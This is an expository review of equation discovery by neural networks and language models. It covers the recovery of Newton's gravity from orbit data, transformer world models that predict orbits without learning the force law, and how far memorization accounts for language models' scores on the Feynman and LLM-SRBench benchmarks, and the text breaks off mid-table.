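Training adjusts F and all the v's together until the predicted accelerations match the data. Because vᵢ divides the sum of the forces, it acts as a mass. Lemos and colleagues fixed only the Sun's v, setting it to 1.

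They then ran PySR on 500 examples of what F computed. Out of more than a hundred million candidates, the formula with the best balance of accuracy and length was

F = −G v₁v₂ d / r³

This is Newton's law in vector form, since the length of d cancels one power of the distance r. The network could not have memorized the law, because it was trained only on orbits.

The formula's predicted orbits stayed close to the true ones for longer than those of the network it came from, which drifted away after several months. Lemos and colleagues then replaced F with the formula and refitted the masses, which cut the average error in the masses from 9.1% to 1.6%. Predictions were then as good as those from Newton's law with the true masses. The preference for short formulas had evidently filtered out the network's small errors.

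The program still estimated the masses of Mercury and Venus poorly. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration under gravity, so the program can infer it only from the body's effect on its neighbours' motion, and these two planets have no moons.

### What was left to find

Lemos and colleagues say openly that the recovery was possible only because they had built in a good deal of physics:

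- Forces act between pairs of bodies, depend on relative position, and add up.
- Acceleration is the total force divided by the mass (Newton's second law).
- Two bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other (Newton's third law).
- Space has no preferred direction, which the network learned from randomly rotated copies of the data.
- Each body has a single number that never changes.

Under these assumptions, the force must point along the line that joins the two bodies. Rotating space around that line leaves the displacement unchanged, so it must also leave the force unchanged, and a force with a sideways component would change. The unknown vector function F therefore reduces to one scalar function of three quantities, f(r, v₁, v₂).

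The researchers also made the search easier. Its only operators were addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and they supplied r as an extra input. Without r, the program would have had to compute √(x² + y² + z²) from the coordinates, but it had no square root operator. With r, the law takes only 13 nodes.

Even the inverse square is easy to find once the mechanics are known. A planet on a circular orbit of radius r and period P has an acceleration of 4π²r/P². Saturn's orbital radius is 9.54 times the Earth's and its period is 29.46 times as long, so its acceleration is 9.54/29.46², or 0.0110, times the Earth's. An inverse-square law gives the same ratio, 1/9.54², because Kepler's third law makes P² proportional to r³.

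The harder part was finding the masses at the same time as the law. The program had no prior information that Jupiter is heavy, and a wrong set of masses would have led to a wrong formula. Finding the masses was a real inference from the data, although it took place within Newton's mechanics.

Similar methods have since recovered other force laws. *SymTorch* (2026) applies symbolic regression to graph networks trained on simulated particles and recovers spring forces, electric forces and repulsions that fall as 1/r and 1/r². *NestyNet. IV. Laws Chosen by Nothing in Advance* (2026) reports an inverse-square law from the orbits of 308 real asteroids. Its constant for the Sun's pull is within 0.06% of the accepted value, and the search still selected the law on 31 asteroids kept out of the fit.

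### Ten million solar systems

In the second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network with none of this physics built in would arrive at Newton's law. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The network learned to predict the next position in the sequence as a language model predicts the next word, so the researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 astronomical units wide, and treated every bin as a separate symbol.

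The transformer predicted orbits very well, with an R² above 0.9999 on new solar systems. For predictions a hundred steps ahead, its squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the transformer had learned more than orbits. They reasoned that a learner's assumptions can be inferred from how it generalises from a few examples, so they fine-tuned the transformer, which means they trained it further on a small new task. In one test, it had to predict the force on the planets of our solar system, given the true force at 1% of the points, or at most about 80 examples. It predicted both the direction and the size of the forces poorly.

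For the symbolic test, the researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict only the strength of the force, using about 9,000 systems of one star and one planet. They then used PySR to search for a formula linking these predictions to the planet's mass m₁, the star's mass m₂ and the distance r. PySR could use addition, multiplication, inverse, sine, cosine and exponential, which are enough to write Newton's law. They ran the search on five random samples, which they call galaxies.

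| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) | a heavier star pulls less |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) | the force is practically constant |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | only the planet's mass matters |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | the star's mass does not matter |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) | only the star's mass matters |

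A control experiment replaced the transformer with a simple method that used the true masses, positions and velocities to look up the two most similar known cases. PySR recovered Newton's law from this method's predictions in all five samples. PySR could therefore find the law when the predictions roughly obeyed it.

### Five formulas, one network

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample, but the formulas don't support a conclusion that strong. According to the paper's appendix, the five samples were different random points from one test set, and the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions. A network with fixed weights computes one function, however odd, so it doesn't change laws from one sample to the next.

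Most likely, no short formula in m₁, m₂ and r described the network's predictions, and each search returned whichever expression happened to fit its 1,000 points. In the formula from sample 3, for example, changing the mass of a typical simulated planet (a hundred-thousandth of the Sun's mass) by 0.01% moves the argument of the sine by nearly five radians, most of a full cycle, so the output is effectively random. The five formulas are therefore not laws that the network had learned, although its forces still did not follow Newton's law.

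The test of force strength was also unfair in one respect, because the control method received the planets' masses directly and the transformer did not. Force depends on a planet's own mass, but that mass has almost no effect on the planet's orbit, which is also why Lemos and colleagues could not weigh Venus accurately. The transformer saw only positions, so it could learn a planet's mass only from the two labelled forces it had for each test orbit.

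Vafa and colleagues ran two other tests that this objection doesn't reach. In the solar-system test they rescaled the forces along each orbit to a maximum of 1, so the planet's mass dropped out, and the transformer still did badly. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies of similar mass, seen from their common centre of mass. The positions then reveal both masses. The search on that network returned

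F ∝ m₁ / exp(r)

Doubling the distance from 10 to 20 units would weaken this force by a factor of about 22,000, where Newton's law gives 4.

### Language models with ten forces

The same paper includes a small experiment with three general language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them. Vafa and colleagues told the model that the planet was orbiting a sun, but called the forces only "outcomes". The model had to write out the outcome at every position. Most of the predictions were poor. PySR extracted simpler formulas from them than from the transformer's predictions, but Vafa and colleagues take these formulas as further evidence of failure.

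Newton's law was certainly in these models' training data, so their failure here was in applying it. The task needed little calculation, as the paper's example prompt shows. One labelled point, at (−26.06, −7.01), has an outcome of 2.908 × 10⁻⁵, and another, at (−26.04, −7.08), has 2.909 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying each outcome by the squared distance gives 0.0212 both times, and dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance at any other position gives the answer there. But the distance hardly changes between those two points, so a model could also have fitted a smooth curve to the numbers without using the law of gravity. Writing out 450 values also tests whether a model can sustain a long, repetitive task, and the sample of five systems is small.

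A later model did better when it could run experiments. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated an invented two-dimensional world where gravity weakens as 1/r and a uniform force pushes everything north. Given up to 16 rounds of experiments, it found the 1/r law and supported it with a textbook argument about how fields spread in two dimensions. It missed the northward force, and the model judge gave its explanation 4 out of 10.

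### How to predict an orbit without a force

Good predictions and a wrong force law are perfectly compatible. Sometimes the data themselves fit more than one law. Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari (2026), in *The Dynamics of Discoverability*, give the example of a planet on a circular orbit of radius R. Gravity accelerates it towards the centre by GM/R². A spring of suitable stiffness would accelerate it by kR. If

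k = GM/R³

the two accelerations are equal at every point the planet ever visits. Both laws predict the same orbit for ever, and no quantity of data from that orbit can separate them.

A different experiment can distinguish the two force fields. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) considers releasing a body in each. In units where the radius and acceleration of the shared orbit are both 1, the body starts from rest at a distance of 2. After 0.4 units of time, the spring has pulled it in to 2cos(0.4), or about 1.84, while under gravity it is still at about 1.98.

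Gallo and colleagues also found the problem in practice. SINDy had none of the true terms on its list, yet it reached an R² of 1.00 on withheld data for two of five trajectories from a small repeating cycle in an atmospheric model.

Orbits of many shapes and sizes remove this ambiguity, and Vafa and colleagues used such orbits. That still doesn't force a network to represent gravity, because Kepler's method predicts every one of them from geometry. For an ellipse with eccentricity e, a measure of how elongated it is, the planet's position follows from Kepler's equation:

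M = E − e sin E

In Kepler's equation, M is an angle that grows steadily with time, and E is an angle that fixes the planet's place on the ellipse. A program can work out the ellipse and the rate of M from past positions, move M forward, solve for E and report the next position, all without calculating a force. According to the appendix of the transformer study, the researchers produced their training orbits by solving this equation. Their data generator therefore predicted the orbits perfectly without a force law, and a transformer that imitated it exactly would not have needed to learn one.

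So predicting the next position can't show which rule a network uses. To find out, researchers have to test it on a task where the rules give different answers, or examine its internal workings, and either method can mislead.

### Is the probe at fault?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning damaged the knowledge it was meant to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment with the transformer's weights frozen and fitted a linear probe, which predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of the network's internal activations. On 50 test sets unlike the training data, the probe's predicted forces had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ones, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning. For Jupiter, the fine-tuned model's correlation was about −0.9, as if the Sun were pushing the planet away.

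A linear probe on the raw positions scored only 0.45, so the frozen network had already carried out much of the conversion from positions to forces. This is good evidence that the transformer contained more about gravity than the fine-tuning test suggested. Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. That explanation fits the solar-system test but not the five strange formulas, because the star's mass varied in the data Vafa and colleagues describe for them.

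The frozen probe didn't yield Newton's law either. Its forces were off by about 25% on average, and symbolic regression on them gave

F ≈ P(r, m₂) + 1/r²

where P is a leftover term. Internò and colleagues say that P vanishes and call 1/r² the recovered law. But any function of r and m₂ can be written as 1/r² plus a remainder, so the form proves nothing unless the remainder is small. Newton's law also multiplies by the star's mass, while here it appears only in the remainder.

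Vafa and colleagues had avoided such probes because a quantity may be readable from a network's activations even if the network never uses it. But fine-tuning can add information that a network lacked. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had failed to learn a simulated supernova. The linear probe's average error of 140% correctly reflected that failure, but full fine-tuning cut the error to 18%. A linear probe tests whether information about force is present in a simple form, while fine-tuning tests whether the network uses it when learning something new from few examples. The evidence so far suggests that the transformer had approximate information about force but did not use it.

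The symbolic search itself can also fail. In *Recovering Irreducible Three-Body Interactions with Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026), some of the harder tests produced the correct force law from only one of two random starts. One failed search is therefore weak evidence that a network has not learned a law. Vafa and colleagues guarded against this by using three restarts per sample and the control method, but the control's predictions were cleaner than those a half-trained network would produce.

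Lemos and colleagues had avoided most of these difficulties through the design of their network. One part of it could only represent a force, so they knew where to apply symbolic regression.

### Two positions instead of a hundred

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) changed the training instead of the probe. They first identified a fault in how Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions. Neighbouring bins began as unrelated symbols, so the transformer had to learn that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. It learned this only roughly, which made it hard to compute distances accurately, and therefore to compute an inverse-square force.

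Liu and colleagues therefore gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first its small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off. Adding random noise to the past positions during training fixed this, and the new version predicted better than one trained on bins. It still didn't represent the force precisely. With 100 past positions as input, linear probes recovered the shape and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. The network seemed to be fitting ellipses, as Kepler did.

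When the transformer's input was limited to the two latest positions, the results reversed. R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

This is the nearest that a general-purpose network in these studies came to Newton, but the restriction supplied much of the physics. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

x(t + Δt) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) + a(Δt)²

where a is the acceleration. A network that sees only the two earlier positions and still predicts the next one accurately has to compute a, or something equivalent to it. Limiting the input to two positions thus builds in the form of Newton's second law, as Lemos and colleagues had done more openly. The task was also easier, because every orbit had a central body of the same mass, and the network never had to find out how the force depends on mass.

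Liu and colleagues did not extract a formula either. They acknowledge that their probes found the force only because they already knew to look for it, and they suggest symbolic regression as a next step. Their results also give little reason to expect that training a network to predict orbits will lead it to Newton's law. The transformer that was given more past positions made better predictions even though it represented the force less well, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two.

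## Language models that already know the Feynman equations

The Feynman equations were a reasonable test for genetic programming because a genetic program uses only the numbers. Renaming a column from "electric charge" to x₀ doesn't change the search. A language model, however, was trained on physics textbooks and many web pages that repeat the same formulas. It may be able to write down the right formula from the column names alone and need the table only for the values of the constants.

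Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-SR*, gave the first clear demonstration. In their method, which is also called LLM-SR, a language model writes skeletons as short Python functions. One Feynman problem concerns the brightness produced by two overlapping beams of light. The prompt described the problem and named the inputs: the intensities I₁ and I₂ of the two waves and the phase difference δ between them. It contained no rows of data. The model's first answer was

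c₁√(I₁I₂) cos δ + c₂I₁ + c₃I₂ + c₄

and the target equation is

I = I₁ + I₂ + 2√(I₁I₂) cos δ

The fitting routine only had to set the constants to 2, 1, 1 and 0. A blind search would also have had to find the formula's structure. The formula has five operators that take two inputs, and by Lample and Charton's count, there are about 176 million trees of that size with four kinds of operator and four possible leaves. That count excludes trees with the square root and the cosine.

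A model that receives the units could also work out some of the laws even if it had never seen them, because dimensional analysis alone was enough to solve 26 of the 100 equations in the original AI Feynman experiment.

### Perplexity and error curves

One recited formula is an anecdote, so Shojaee and colleagues looked for a measurement that covered the whole set. They used perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts a given text. A model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a formula of N tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the perplexity is

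PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | all earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1. If it gives each token of a ten-token formula a probability of 0.8, the perplexity is 1.25, and the model will write exactly that formula in about 11% of attempts. If each probability is 0.1, the perplexity is 10 and the chance is one in ten billion.

Shojaee and colleagues gave the open model Mixtral-8x7B a description of each problem and calculated the perplexity of the true equation. The median for the Feynman problems was far below the values for three problems that they had written themselves. One of the new problems was an oscillator whose velocity v changes at the rate

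F sin(ωx) − αv³ − βx³ − γxv − x cos x

This comparison is weak evidence of memorization. Nobody could predict the term x cos x from a description of an oscillator, because the researchers chose the formula to be unlike the well-known ones. A model that understood some physics but had memorized no equations would also predict F = qE more easily. Low perplexity shows that a model can predict the equation from its context, but not whether it does so from memory or by working the law out. Either is a problem for a benchmark meant to test inference from data.

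The second measurement was the error curve, which plots the best error so far against the number of rounds. With GPT-3.5 as the language model, LLM-SR reached low errors on the Feynman problems in fewer than 20 rounds, and often in the first. Each round produces four skeletons, so it needed fewer than 80 skeletons. On the new problems the error fell more slowly, over runs of about 2,500 rounds.

Short formulas are easier for every method, which could explain part of the difference. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) reports that a search without any language model, given exact values and the units, recovered 88 of 115 Feynman equations, with a median time of 30 seconds over the whole set. Finding an equation quickly is therefore poor evidence that a language model recalled it. But that search was allowed 1,400 rounds of mutation on each problem. A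 language model's success in fewer than 80 guesses, the first made before it has had any feedback from the data, is much harder to explain without prior knowledge.

### The same data with and without names

A better experiment keeps the equations and the data fixed and changes only the words. *LLM-ACES* did this with ODEBench, a set of 63 dynamical systems, most of them from a well-known textbook by Steven Strogatz. One version used the usual names, while the other replaced every name with a neutral label such as x₀ and removed all words that pointed to a subject. The model, Qwen3-32B, had 100 rounds to improve its equation, and in each round it received its best attempt so far and the error.

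| Problems | Exact recoveries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Feynman equations | 31 of 120 | 25.8% |
| ODEBench with names | 17 of 63 | 27.0% |
| ODEBench without names | 2 of 63 | 3.2% |

Including the names raised the number of recoveries from two to 17. Some names practically give the answer, because a student who has taken the relevant course can write down the Van der Pol or Lotka–Volterra equations from the name alone.

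The Feynman result is less informative, although *LLM-ACES* treats it as a sign of extensive recall. The test had no anonymised version for comparison, and the model had 100 rounds of feedback, so it may have found some of the 31 equations by trial and error. Recovering a quarter of the equations is also not a high score, since the AI Feynman program recovered 53% in SRBench without knowing any physics by name.

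The errors in the anonymised runs levelled off at around 10⁻⁴, on a scale where that means being wrong by about 1% of the typical output. A lenient test of numeric fit would hardly have shown that the model had lost nearly all its correct equations.

### Five attempts with no data

In all of these experiments except the perplexity measurement, the model or the fitting routine had access to data. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, asked models to write down formulas without any data. They measured cold recall, which is a model's ability to write the target equation from a description of the variables alone. The procedure has four steps:

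1. The model receives the name, symbol, unit and description of the target quantity and of each input, with typical ranges for the inputs. It gets no measurements and no reference to a publication.
2. The prompt asks it to use only its own knowledge and write the standard formula as a Python function.
3. The researchers repeat this five times, with some randomness in the model's output.
4. A model judge, GPT-4.1, compares each function with the true formula. If at least three of the five match, the equation counts as recalled.

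The judge ignores coefficient values and accepts rearranged formulas, but it requires the correct exponents, number of terms, variables and type of function. Huang and colleagues compared 135 of its verdicts on research formulas with the majority view of five experts and found 89% agreement. Corrected for chance, the agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect, within the range of 0.62 to 0.88 that they found between pairs of experts.

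The test covered ten OpenAI models, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-6. On average, they recalled 58.8% of the Feynman equations, and GPT-6 recalled 76.0%. GPT-6's rate on formulas from recent research was less than half as high, so the judge was not passing every answer.

GPT-6 did about as well without data as the NestyNet search did with exact data, since 88 out of 115 is 76.5%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the sets of equations differ slightly and the recall test ignores coefficients. But a method that uses no data can now score in the seventies on the Feynman equations.

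The three-out-of-five rule also makes the recall figures understate how often a model would produce the correct formula from memory in a real run. Suppose a model writes the correct formula in one attempt out of five. The equation then has only about a 6% chance of counting as recalled, because that takes at least three matches. But a method like LLM-SR draws thousands of skeletons from the model. It would almost certainly draw the correct one within the first 80, and would need the data only to pick it out.

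A high recall rate doesn't prove that a model relied on memory when it was given data. It might have worked only from the data, and its score would look the same either way.

### Anonymous variables

Benchmarks can make known equations harder to recognize by calling the variables x₀, x₁ and x₂ and leaving out the problem description. Removing only the description leaves a large part of the help in place, because the textbook symbols are also clues. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested several models on 26 scientific equations and varied only the naming. Llama-70B found 10 of the equations with abstract names and 17 with the usual letters, such as v, m and t, but no explanation of what they stood for. It found all 26 when the prompt also spelled out the names. GPT-4o went from 15 to 22 when the usual letters replaced abstract names.

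The drawback of thorough anonymising is that it also removes knowledge any scientist would use. A biologist who measures growth against temperature expects a peak somewhere, since cells die when they get too hot. That expectation is not a memorized formula, and forbidding it in real research would be perverse.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, measured how much such knowledge improves predictions. They gave five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, rows from 20 real datasets in nine fields and asked them to predict the output for new rows. The models predicted numbers rather than formulas, so the results apply to equation discovery only by analogy. Adding the correct variable names raised the median R² by 0.343 with five example rows, but by only 0.04 with 100 rows. Names help most when data are scarce, which is often when a scientist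 would want help.

Most of the gain disappeared when Ma and colleagues kept the names but attached them to the wrong columns, which suggests that it didn't come from a general hint about the subject. The models also did well on six datasets published after their training data ended, so memorized datasets are not the main explanation. With names but no example rows, the median R² was −0.335, which is worse than always predicting the mean. The models seem to have known roughly how the quantities were related without knowing the numbers.

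A second experiment shows what names can add that data cannot. The sideways bending of a beam under load depends on the width b and depth h of its cross-section as

deflection ∝ 1/(bh³)

Width (b) and depth (h) were equal in every example given to the models, so the correct formula, 1/(bh³), and the swapped version, 1/(b³h), fit the data equally well. The two differ by a factor of four for a beam twice as deep as it is wide. With neutral labels, the models' predictions favored neither formula. With the correct names, the predictions matched the correct formula, and when the researchers swapped the names, the predictions generally treated whichever variable was labeled depth as the depth. A method given only the numbers could do no better than guess between the two formulas.

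The same knowledge makes predictions worse when the data conflict with it. Ma and colleagues replaced the examples with ones that followed the swapped formula. They scored the predictions from +1, for full agreement with the textbook relation, to −1, for full agreement with the swapped one. When all five examples contradicted the textbook, the median score was −0.86 with neutral labels but only −0.24 with names. In a task on soil strength, the models kept following the names as if they had seen no examples. The effect ranged from strong in Gemini 3 Flash to almost absent in DeepSeek-V3.2, and it faded as the number of contrary examples rose towards 20.

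On this evidence, anonymising variable names seems appropriate only for some purposes. It stops a model from recalling the law, but also from using the knowledge that depth matters more than width. A system that scores badly without names may still be a good assistant to someone who has 20 measurements and knows which quantities were measured.

### Does prior knowledge count?

Shojaee and colleagues designed LLM-SR to use what scientists already know, which they criticize older programs for ignoring. BACON's makers did the opposite, deliberately restricting it to weak methods so that its successes would be evidence about discovery in a new field. But most science takes place in established fields. A physicist who measures a force between charges can sensibly think of Coulomb's law without deriving it from scratch.

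There is good evidence that such knowledge helps with formulas that no model can have memorized. One new problem in *LLM-SR* was the growth rate of bacteria as a function of their density, their food supply, the temperature and the acidity. The researchers kept the general shape of the accepted model but invented new expressions for temperature and acidity. Outside the range of the training data, LLM-SR had a normalised error of 0.026 with GPT-3.5 and 0.004 with Mixtral. PySR's error was 1.01, about the same as predicting the mean every time. On an oscillator problem, results became considerably worse when the researchers removed the description of the problem and its variables. These results show that general knowledge improved the method's guesses, but they measure fit, so they don't show that it found the true formula.

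The defence is right about usefulness, but that doesn't make the Feynman scores evidence of inference, which needs a different test. To test usefulness, researchers should give a system everything a scientist would have, including variable names and units, and set it problems nobody has solved. To test whether it can infer a law from data, they have to make sure it can't get the law any other way. The Feynman equations with variable names attached can't isolate inference, for the reasons above, and they are a weak test of usefulness, since anyone who has a table with columns labelled force, charge and electric field can look up F = qE.

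Many researchers now accept at least the first half of this. The review *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that famous equations make discovery hard to tell from memorisation, and it recommends testing future systems on genuinely new problems. *Deliberate Evolution* (2026) rejects both SRBench and Matsubara and colleagues' rebuilt Feynman tables as tests for methods that use language models. The rebuilt tables change the numbers but not the laws, so they don't prevent recall. Their realistic constants might even make a law easier to recognise, since a constant of 6.674 × 10⁻¹¹ is a strong hint that gravity is involved.

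A compromise is to run each problem several times with different amounts of information. *PhysGym* (2025) does this at four levels of prior knowledge, using physics problems in which the model chooses its own experiments. Removing information hurt performance most on problems with seven to nine variables, and models shifted from recognising the problem to exploring it. Scoring the same problems with and without names is more informative than either score alone, because the difference shows how much the names contributed.

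### Feynman scores in 2026

Papers still report Feynman results for language models. In *SymbolicLM*, Yao, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 160,000 synthetic equations to write formulas directly from numbers, with a few rounds of refinement afterwards. On 119 Feynman equations, its accuracy within a tolerance was 64.7% (77 equations), against 63.9% (76 equations) for PySR. The paper calls this the highest rate of symbolic recovery, but it is a measure of numeric fit. For the skeleton, which is closer to recovery, the paper reports 57.98% (69 equations).

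It isn't clear how much of this came from the data. The standard prompt in *SymbolicLM* gives the name and physical dimensions of every variable along with 200 data points. If Yao and colleagues used it for the Feynman equations, their model had the same information as the models in the cold-recall test, plus data. Its skeleton score is almost identical to the 58.8% that Huang and colleagues' ten models averaged with no data. The match may well be a coincidence, since the scoring differs and the model behind SymbolicLM is probably much smaller than GPT-6 and may have memorized less. Running the cold-recall test on SymbolicLM would be an easy way to find out.

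Yao and colleagues trained a version without physical information, and it did nearly as well, with 43.0% within tolerance compared with 43.8%. But they made this comparison on synthetic equations, to which they had assigned physical quantities at random, requiring only that the units balance. A model could therefore learn nothing about a formula from a name such as "pressure" except the quantity's units. In the Feynman set, the names come from the actual laws and could help a model recall them, so the experiment can't rule out recall there.

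A Feynman score is easier to interpret for a model that receives only numbers. NeSymReS is a network trained solely on synthetic formulas, so its training data included no physics texts. It accepts at most three input variables, which limits it to 51 of the 100 equations. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) confirms the originally reported accuracy of 65% to 75% on these. This shows that a network can learn to infer short formulas from numbers, though many of the targets are so short that they must resemble formulas in its training set.

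A general language model given anonymous columns would be in a similar position, except that it would still have learned what physics formulas tend to look like. The relativistic factor 1/√(1 − v²/c²) appears in at least three of the formulas that *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression* lists with neutral names, and a model that tries it early will do well on all of them. Familiarity with textbook forms is a legitimate advantage in a search for physical laws, but the Feynman set can't show whether it would help with a law of an unfamiliar kind.

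The main experiments in *LLM-ACES* give some idea of what a language model adds once the names are removed. The model suggests which operators to allow but never writes an equation itself. PySR searches with those operators, and the method requests new data where the candidate equations disagree. It recovered the true structure of 26 out of 30 anonymised systems, compared with 23 when a simple statistical rule chose the operators instead. Each system was run once, so the difference of three could easily be due to chance.

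## LLM-SRBench: equations built to defeat recall

In LLM-SRBench, Shojaee and colleagues changed the equations instead of hiding the variable names. The benchmark has 239 problems: 111 in LSR-Transform, which are Feynman equations solved for a different variable, and 128 in LSR-Synth, which add invented terms to well-known equations. Every problem comes with a written description, so a model can still use subject knowledge.

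### Familiar laws turned around

One Feynman equation gives the mean energy E of a driven oscillator with mass m, amplitude x, driving frequency ω and natural frequency ω₀:

E = ¼m(ω² + ω₀²)x²

LSR-Transform asks for the mass instead:

m = 4E / ((ω² + ω₀²)x²)

The data table hardly changes, because the columns for E and m swap roles. GPT-4o then writes a new description of the problem, which is now to find the mass an oscillator needs to store a given energy, as an engineer might well want to do. Shojaee and colleagues admit that other rearrangements make less physical sense, such as solving the same equation for ω, which gives the square root of a difference.

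Taking each input in turn as the new output produced 471 candidates from the 100 original equations. Algebra software could not solve 53 of them. Kepler's equation, M = E − e sin E, similarly has no ordinary formula for E. Shojaee and colleagues then dropped 307 candidates that were much longer than typical Feynman equations, leaving 111, because they wanted the difficulty to come from unfamiliar form rather than length. But this filter also kept the equations that are easiest to rearrange, so a model that has memorized the original needs only a line or two of algebra to derive the new form.

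LLM-SRBench also reports excluding any problem that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, could solve without data. The reported counts don't allow for any such exclusions, since 471 − 53 − 307 is already 111, the final number of problems. Llama later solved about four of the 111 without data, so the filter was not very strict.

### Known terms plus invented ones

The LSR-Synth problems cover reaction rates, population growth, oscillators and the stress in a strained material. One of the chemistry problems concerns the rate at which a concentration A changes:

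dA/dt = −kA² + k_z A²/(1 + βA⁴)

A model could write down the first term, textbook second-order kinetics, from the description, but it has to infer the second, invented term from the data. At low concentrations βA⁴ is negligible, so the two terms combine into (k_z − k)A². At high concentrations the invented term shrinks as 1/A². A model can therefore infer its shape only from data between these extremes. With k = 0.2, k_z = 0.5 and β = 1, for example, the concentration settles at about 1.11, where the two terms cancel.

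GPT-4o proposed both the known and the invented terms. Each combination then had to pass several checks:

- A numerical solver had to be able to solve the equation.
- GPT-4o had to judge the equation new for its subject.
- The solution had to behave sensibly, without blowing up or staying constant, and had to differ from the solutions of other problems.
- Two experts had to find the equation and its plotted data plausible.

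The novelty check is the weakest of these, because the model that proposed the terms also judged whether they were new. The published list of equations contains repeats as well. One population problem combines logistic growth with a cube-root-like term, rP(1 − P/K) + rP^0.33, and another adds a further rP. But

rP(1 − P/K) + rP = 2rP(1 − P/(2K))

which is logistic growth again with different constants. The two problems therefore have the same skeleton, and so does at least one other pair among the 24 in biology.

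The invented terms also recur. Each of the 36 chemistry problems combines one or two of four known terms with one of seven invented terms, such as sin(ωA), cos(log(A + 1)) and A^0.33.

Each problem has 5,000 data points. In the materials problems, the points form a grid of strains and temperatures, and the 500 at the highest temperatures serve as the out-of-range test. In the other subjects, the points appear to follow a single simulated run from time 0 to time 60, with the last 500 held back for that test. This creates the same difficulty as the planet on a circular orbit. If the true law is first-order decay, dA/dt = −kA, then A = A₀e^(−kt) along one run. The formula −kA₀e^(−kt), which doesn't contain A at all, therefore fits every row exactly and also passes the later-time test. The more complicated LSR-Synth laws will rarely have another exact formula that is also short, but close approximations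 are easy to find when the inputs are confined to one curve.

### The first scores

Shojaee and colleagues tested three methods with three language models that were already modest in 2025: Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini. The strongest method was their own LLM-SR, which keeps ten populations of Python functions. Each prompt contains two earlier functions from one population, labelled as successive versions, and an instruction to write a better one. The model writes four candidates, the fitting routine chooses values for up to ten constants in each, and the candidates with the smallest errors become examples in later prompts. The score doesn't penalise long formulas. LaSR, the next best, runs PySR while a language model describes what the good formulas have in common and uses these ideas to guide some of the changes.

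The table gives the best result from any combination of method and model. Numeric accuracy here means that every test prediction falls within 10% of the true value.

| Problems | Number | Symbolic, best with a language model | Numeric, best with a language model | Symbolic, PySR | Numeric, PySR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSR-Transform | 111 | 31.5% | 50.5% | 8.1% | 56.8% |
| Chemistry | 36 | 11.1% | 66.7% | 0% | 41.7% |
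| Biology | 24 | 25.3% | 58.3% | 0% | 25.0% |
| Physics | 43 | 9.9% | 36.4% | 4.5% | 29.6% |
| Materials | 25 | 28.1% | 88.3% | 0% | 68.0% |

The paper's headline figure for LSR-Synth, 28.1%, covers only the materials problems. No combination of method and model did nearly as well on the whole set. LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini recovered between 13% and 14% of the 128 equations.

Many formulas fitted the data well but were wrong. In one chemistry problem, the true rate was a multiple of A plus a multiple of cos(log(A + 1)). LLM-SR with Llama returned a cubic polynomial in A plus a multiple of t, much like a Taylor series approximating a sine over a short range.

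As a baseline, Shojaee and colleagues had each model write equations from the description alone, without data. GPT-4o-mini found 7.2% of the rearranged equations this way, Llama 3.6% and GPT-3.5 2.1%. On LSR-Synth, all three scored zero, except that GPT-4o-mini scored 4.5% in physics. The invented terms therefore prevented recall, as intended. At the time, rearranging equations seemed to prevent it almost as well.

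Shojaee and colleagues also found that LSR-Transform problems were harder than original Feynman equations of the same length, and took this as a sign that rearranging the equations had blocked recall. PySR's results cast some doubt on that interpretation. PySR cannot recall equations, so an unfamiliar form alone should not lower its score, yet it recovered only 8.1% of the rearranged equations, compared with 26.7% of Matsubara and colleagues' rebuilt Feynman set. The settings and scoring differed, but rearrangement may also have made the equations harder to find for reasons unrelated to memory. Running PySR on both versions under the same conditions would have helped to separate this added difficulty from the effect of blocking recall.

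The comparison between PySR and LLM-SR also suggests recall. For the rearranged equations, PySR's formulas fitted the data more often than LLM-SR's (56.8% against 39.6%) but had the right form only about a quarter as often as LLM-SR's. LLM-SR probably still benefited from its language model's prior knowledge of what kind of formula was likely.

### Rearranged equations from memory

Stronger models soon undermined LSR-Transform. Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, repeated the test without data on five newer models and set the results beside the three original ones:

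| Model | Rearranged equations found without data |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6% |
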